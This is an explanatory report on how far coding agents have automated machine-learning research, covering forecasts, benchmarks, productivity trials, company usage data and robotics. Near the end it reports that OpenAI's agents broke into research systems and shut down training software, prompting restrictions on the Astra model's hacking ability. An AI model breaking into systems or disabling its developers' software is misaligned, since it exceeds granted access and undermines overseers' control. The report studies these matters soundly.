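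That training would work best for experiments that end in a number. A decision about which problem to study is harder to score, because its benefit may take years to appear and may depend on what other researchers do. Kokotajlo and Lifland recognise that checking whether code passes its tests is easier than judging whether research makes a substantial contribution. They suggest training tasks that would have answers, such as reproducing a published result or predicting an experiment's outcome. They also suggest asking a model whose training data end six months ago to identify the most promising discoveries since then.

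They also point out that some coding work is hard to score, such as writing secure code that does what a scientist intended, so a company that had built a superhuman coder would already have made progress on this problem. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would also be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. They give a 55% chance that it would first need new kinds of training tasks, and a 30% chance that it would need a scientific advance that would take people alone roughly 2 to 15 years.

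A fivefold speed-up would reduce a five-year scientific problem to one year if fast coding helps as much with finding a new idea as with ordinary engineering. If progress is held up by a lack of good judgement, a better coder may help much less.

### How the forecasts changed

Automated research could slow down if ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner argued that the efficiency of algorithms had improved about 100-fold in four years while the relevant research staff at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. On those figures, each improvement would give automated researchers more than enough extra capacity to find the next one.

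The AI Futures Project later concluded that its *AI 2027* forecast had neglected this problem. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) explains that the earlier model had implicitly treated each gain in software efficiency as no harder to achieve than the last. The earlier model had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, partly because of a bug. Correcting these two errors delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about two years. Accounting for the chips needed for experiments added about another year, and slower growth in chips and staff added one more. Under Lifland's median settings, these changes and some smaller ones moved the date from January 2027 to December 2031.

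The revision also lowered the estimated likelihood of an intelligence explosion. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if better research taste were the only source of improvement, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations.

The forecasts then became shorter again, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder. It arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

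In mid-2026, AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly and judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In a simpler calculation, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers about twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That points to spring 2028, a year later than in the scenario but much sooner than the December model had suggested.

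### How robots would benefit

Aschenbrenner calls robotics "primarily an ML algorithms problem". Because robot data is scarce, he expects progress to require better training methods that use general-purpose models, simulation, and trial and error. If people haven't found those methods by the time AI can automate research, he expects AI to find them.

Expecting coding models to automate machine-learning research is very different from expecting them to control robots well. A model that can't tell from a photograph whether a gripper is holding a cup could still design and train another network that can. The models' poor results at direct control in July 2026 are therefore not evidence against the expectation about research, and GPT-6 Astra's later success is evidence for it only if coding agents did much of the research that made Astra better.

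But the argument is difficult to apply to robotics, because trials on real robots are slow and simulation is unreliable for handling objects. Aschenbrenner accepts that physical testing and building the first robots could cause a delay, though he expects it to last no more than a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* discusses the related objection that factories and regulation could slow automation of the economy even if AI research accelerated.

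Aschenbrenner also thinks robot hardware is well on its way to being solved. If Brooks is right that robots need touch sensors, a better training algorithm will not be enough. Automated researchers could help design the sensors, but someone would still have to manufacture them, fit them to robots and collect data with them before a new policy could learn to use them.

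## How much machine-learning research do coding agents now do?

In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed without human help nearly half of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours. Two years earlier, the best agent in OpenAI's test won a medal in about one in six data-science contests. People still choose the research questions, and it is harder to establish how much research as a whole has sped up.

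### History: contests and one-day problems, 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI published MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set of data. An agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each contest. The researchers compared its score with the original leaderboard, where a medal in a large contest means finishing in about the top 10%. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's o1-preview model, earned a medal in 16.9% of the contests with one try at each and 34.1% with eight. By January 2026 an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had raised the single-try rate to 56.4%.

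In a Kaggle contest, someone has already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided how to score the answers. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, leaves more of the work to the agent. It has seven open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program for graphics processors or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger model. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

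The experts made better use of extra time than the agents did. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents produced workable solutions very quickly, and one of them wrote a faster graphics program than any of the experts did.

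METR later added the RE-Bench problems to the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. In January 2026, it enlarged this set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that the enlarged set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models had become too good at the tasks.

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Agents received each paper without its code, so they had to write the programs and run the experiments themselves. With help from the papers' authors, the researchers divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model graded each one. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates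 in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. As in RE-Bench, the model scored higher at first, but the people later overtook it.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In these tests, agents worked alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 to study how AI affects people's ordinary work. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks from large public software projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

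Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. They knew their projects extremely well, so AI could add little, and they had to spend time checking and correcting its code. The trial didn't cover machine-learning research, and its models are now far out of date. Its more lasting result is that skilled people were wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work.

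This makes staff surveys a poor way to measure research speed. In May 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence because few people took part, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people estimate such effects badly.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools from August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. Timing the work had also become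 difficult, since a programmer might start several agents on different jobs and do something else while they ran.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gets around the refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one in RE-Bench. The researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and counted only active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

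That figure compares two models released within the same year, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the speed of a script is easy to measure, and nobody had to decide whether the script was worth improving. A similar trial with a less clearly defined goal would be more informative about research.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's time horizons show the fastest progress. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with METR's January estimate of about 4.3 months. The models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

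A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 27-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

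The human times come mostly from contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They were new to each task, so they worked more like recent hires than like people who already knew the project. The tasks were self-contained and had a clear test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

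Two statistical checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which the person failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

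The other check is whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long 228 tasks took people with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this evidence, the doublings of the past year represent more progress than some earlier ones.

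### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and allows people to step in. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision to advance machine learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

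According to the same post, until June 2026 agents ran for fewer hours in total than OpenAI's researchers worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. The median researcher was using just over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, which had risen to $2,400 by the company's November update. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts daily bills at up to $23,000.

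Spending measures only how much researchers use agents, so the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) are more useful. The table gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported by EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
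|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, even though programming is the skill they have practised most. This code has to run very efficiently on the company's own systems, which may be why it is harder than the programming in public benchmarks.

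OpenAI's September analysis used an AI agent to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the coding agent had succeeded. It left out cases where the outcome was unclear. The mix of tasks also wasn't fixed, because researchers choose what to delegate. The rise in success understates the agents' improvement if researchers delegated harder work as the agents got better, but overstates it if researchers merely learned which tasks to avoid.

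OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing it, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents' work in all six phases grew between January and August. Writing code was already the largest use in January, and technical help and monitoring grew notably. Several teams held sessions to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Fewer people came to these sessions, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small part of what agents wrote. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

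### Why the company figures look worse than the benchmarks

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on the company's own work was probably no more than a few hours. METR's longest 50% horizon was 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts of very rapid progress wrongly rely on the longer figure. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as a similar one from Google. By these calculations, OpenAI's agents would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap between benchmark and internal horizons widened between June and October.

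The calculation has some weaknesses. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's measurements. Some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible, because the idea doesn't work or the request leaves out something the agent needs. If a quarter of all the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach an 80% success rate. The 50% horizon would be affected much less.

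Part of the gap also comes from whose hours are counted. A researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code and may finish in three hours what would take one of METR's contractors days. An agent, like the contractor, starts with less of that knowledge. Naam's main point still holds, since a company can't replace a researcher with an agent that does well only on self-contained problems. OpenAI's figures are the better guide to how much of the work agents do now, but METR's are better for tracking how fast the models improve, because METR's tasks don't change with researchers' habits.

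### Research with a score and research without one

In August 2026, agents at Anthropic did well at a research task with a clear measure of success. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each kind had a test, so an agent could try a method, measure the result and try another. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

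This goes well beyond making a script run faster, because the agents had to devise the methods. But people had already identified the ten failures and written the tests for them. The agents were not asked to discover new kinds of failure or to notice when a test had stopped measuring the right thing.

In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton tested that kind of judgement with *TASTE* (2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs it would often score from 40% to 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

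Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three of them. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance (Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). With so few pairs, Astra's low score may be bad luck, but there is no sign of the rapid improvement that the same generation of models showed at coding.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who sometimes choose badly, so a model with good but unusual judgement would score poorly. People would match the labels only about three-quarters of the time, and nobody carried out all the proposals to see which would have worked.

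METR's November update included other hard-to-score work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving at hard-to-score tasks too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was unsurprised by the results.

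The difference is to be expected if reinforcement learning explains much of the progress in coding, because developers can't quickly score a choice of research direction. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for that set-up, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

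The gap would matter less if agents could run so many experiments that they didn't need to choose them well. This may be realistic for small models, and it is roughly how the agents at Anthropic worked. But a full-scale training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so a company can run only a few and someone has to choose which ones.

### Has research as a whole become faster?

More completed tasks don't necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and, in August, ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company also had far more chips, which would have increased the number of experiments anyway. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

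The amount of code is particularly hard to interpret, as a post by Thomas Kwa of METR and the discussion below it show. If researchers spend half their time coding, and each result needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the results and code they produce. If a company's code output much more than doubles, either some of the extra code contributes little, or researchers have found ways to replace thinking and planning with more experiments. Research would more than double in speed only in the second case. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree about which assumptions are right.

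The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

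If just over half of the extra speed came from AI, then AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5. That agrees with Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier of at least 1.5, and with Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast for this period. Some specialists had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies largely on an index that combines benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's criticism that benchmarks favour abilities that are easy to check still applies to it. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress made a single jump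 with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate, though one could argue this from the released models alone.

The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

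Agents can also delay research. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had broken into its research systems and shut down part of its training software. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and brought the software back with tighter restrictions. In August, it restricted Astra again because of the model's hacking ability. The chips assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved other models onto most of them, so the total barely changed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the whole industry would slow down voluntarily.

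### Have agents sped up robotics research?

The wider argument requires agents to do more than improve scores on text benchmarks. Nobody appears to have compared the pace of robotics research with and without agents, so the evidence comes from individual jobs, such as the policies agents trained in Anthropic's tests and in ENPIRE, and the robot program an engineer at Toloka built with Astra in a couple of evenings.

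METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt Toropov's estimate that such a program once took months, though he is unlikely to have misremembered a few evenings of work as months. The bigger problem is that the program often failed, so it may not have been as good as what the engineers would have delivered. Project Fetch had a proper comparison group, but its volunteers connected and programmed a robot rather than doing research.

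Agents may have helped robotics more by improving general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra is the obvious case, since it beat specialised robot models soon after its release in September. But the timing suggests that agents were not the main cause of its success. OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its researchers until June, and the company was already running experiments on Astra-class models in July, so much of the work behind Astra must have happened while researchers were still working more hours than agents. OpenAI's breakdown sorts agents' work by phase, not by subject, so it can't show how much agents contributed to the vision and spatial skills that probably made Astra good with robots.

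Agents could play a larger part in building the next generation of models, but testing on real robots will remain slow. Suppose an agent writes 100 new policies overnight and each needs 100 trials. If a trial takes one minute, including putting the objects back, a single robot would need almost seven days of continuous work.
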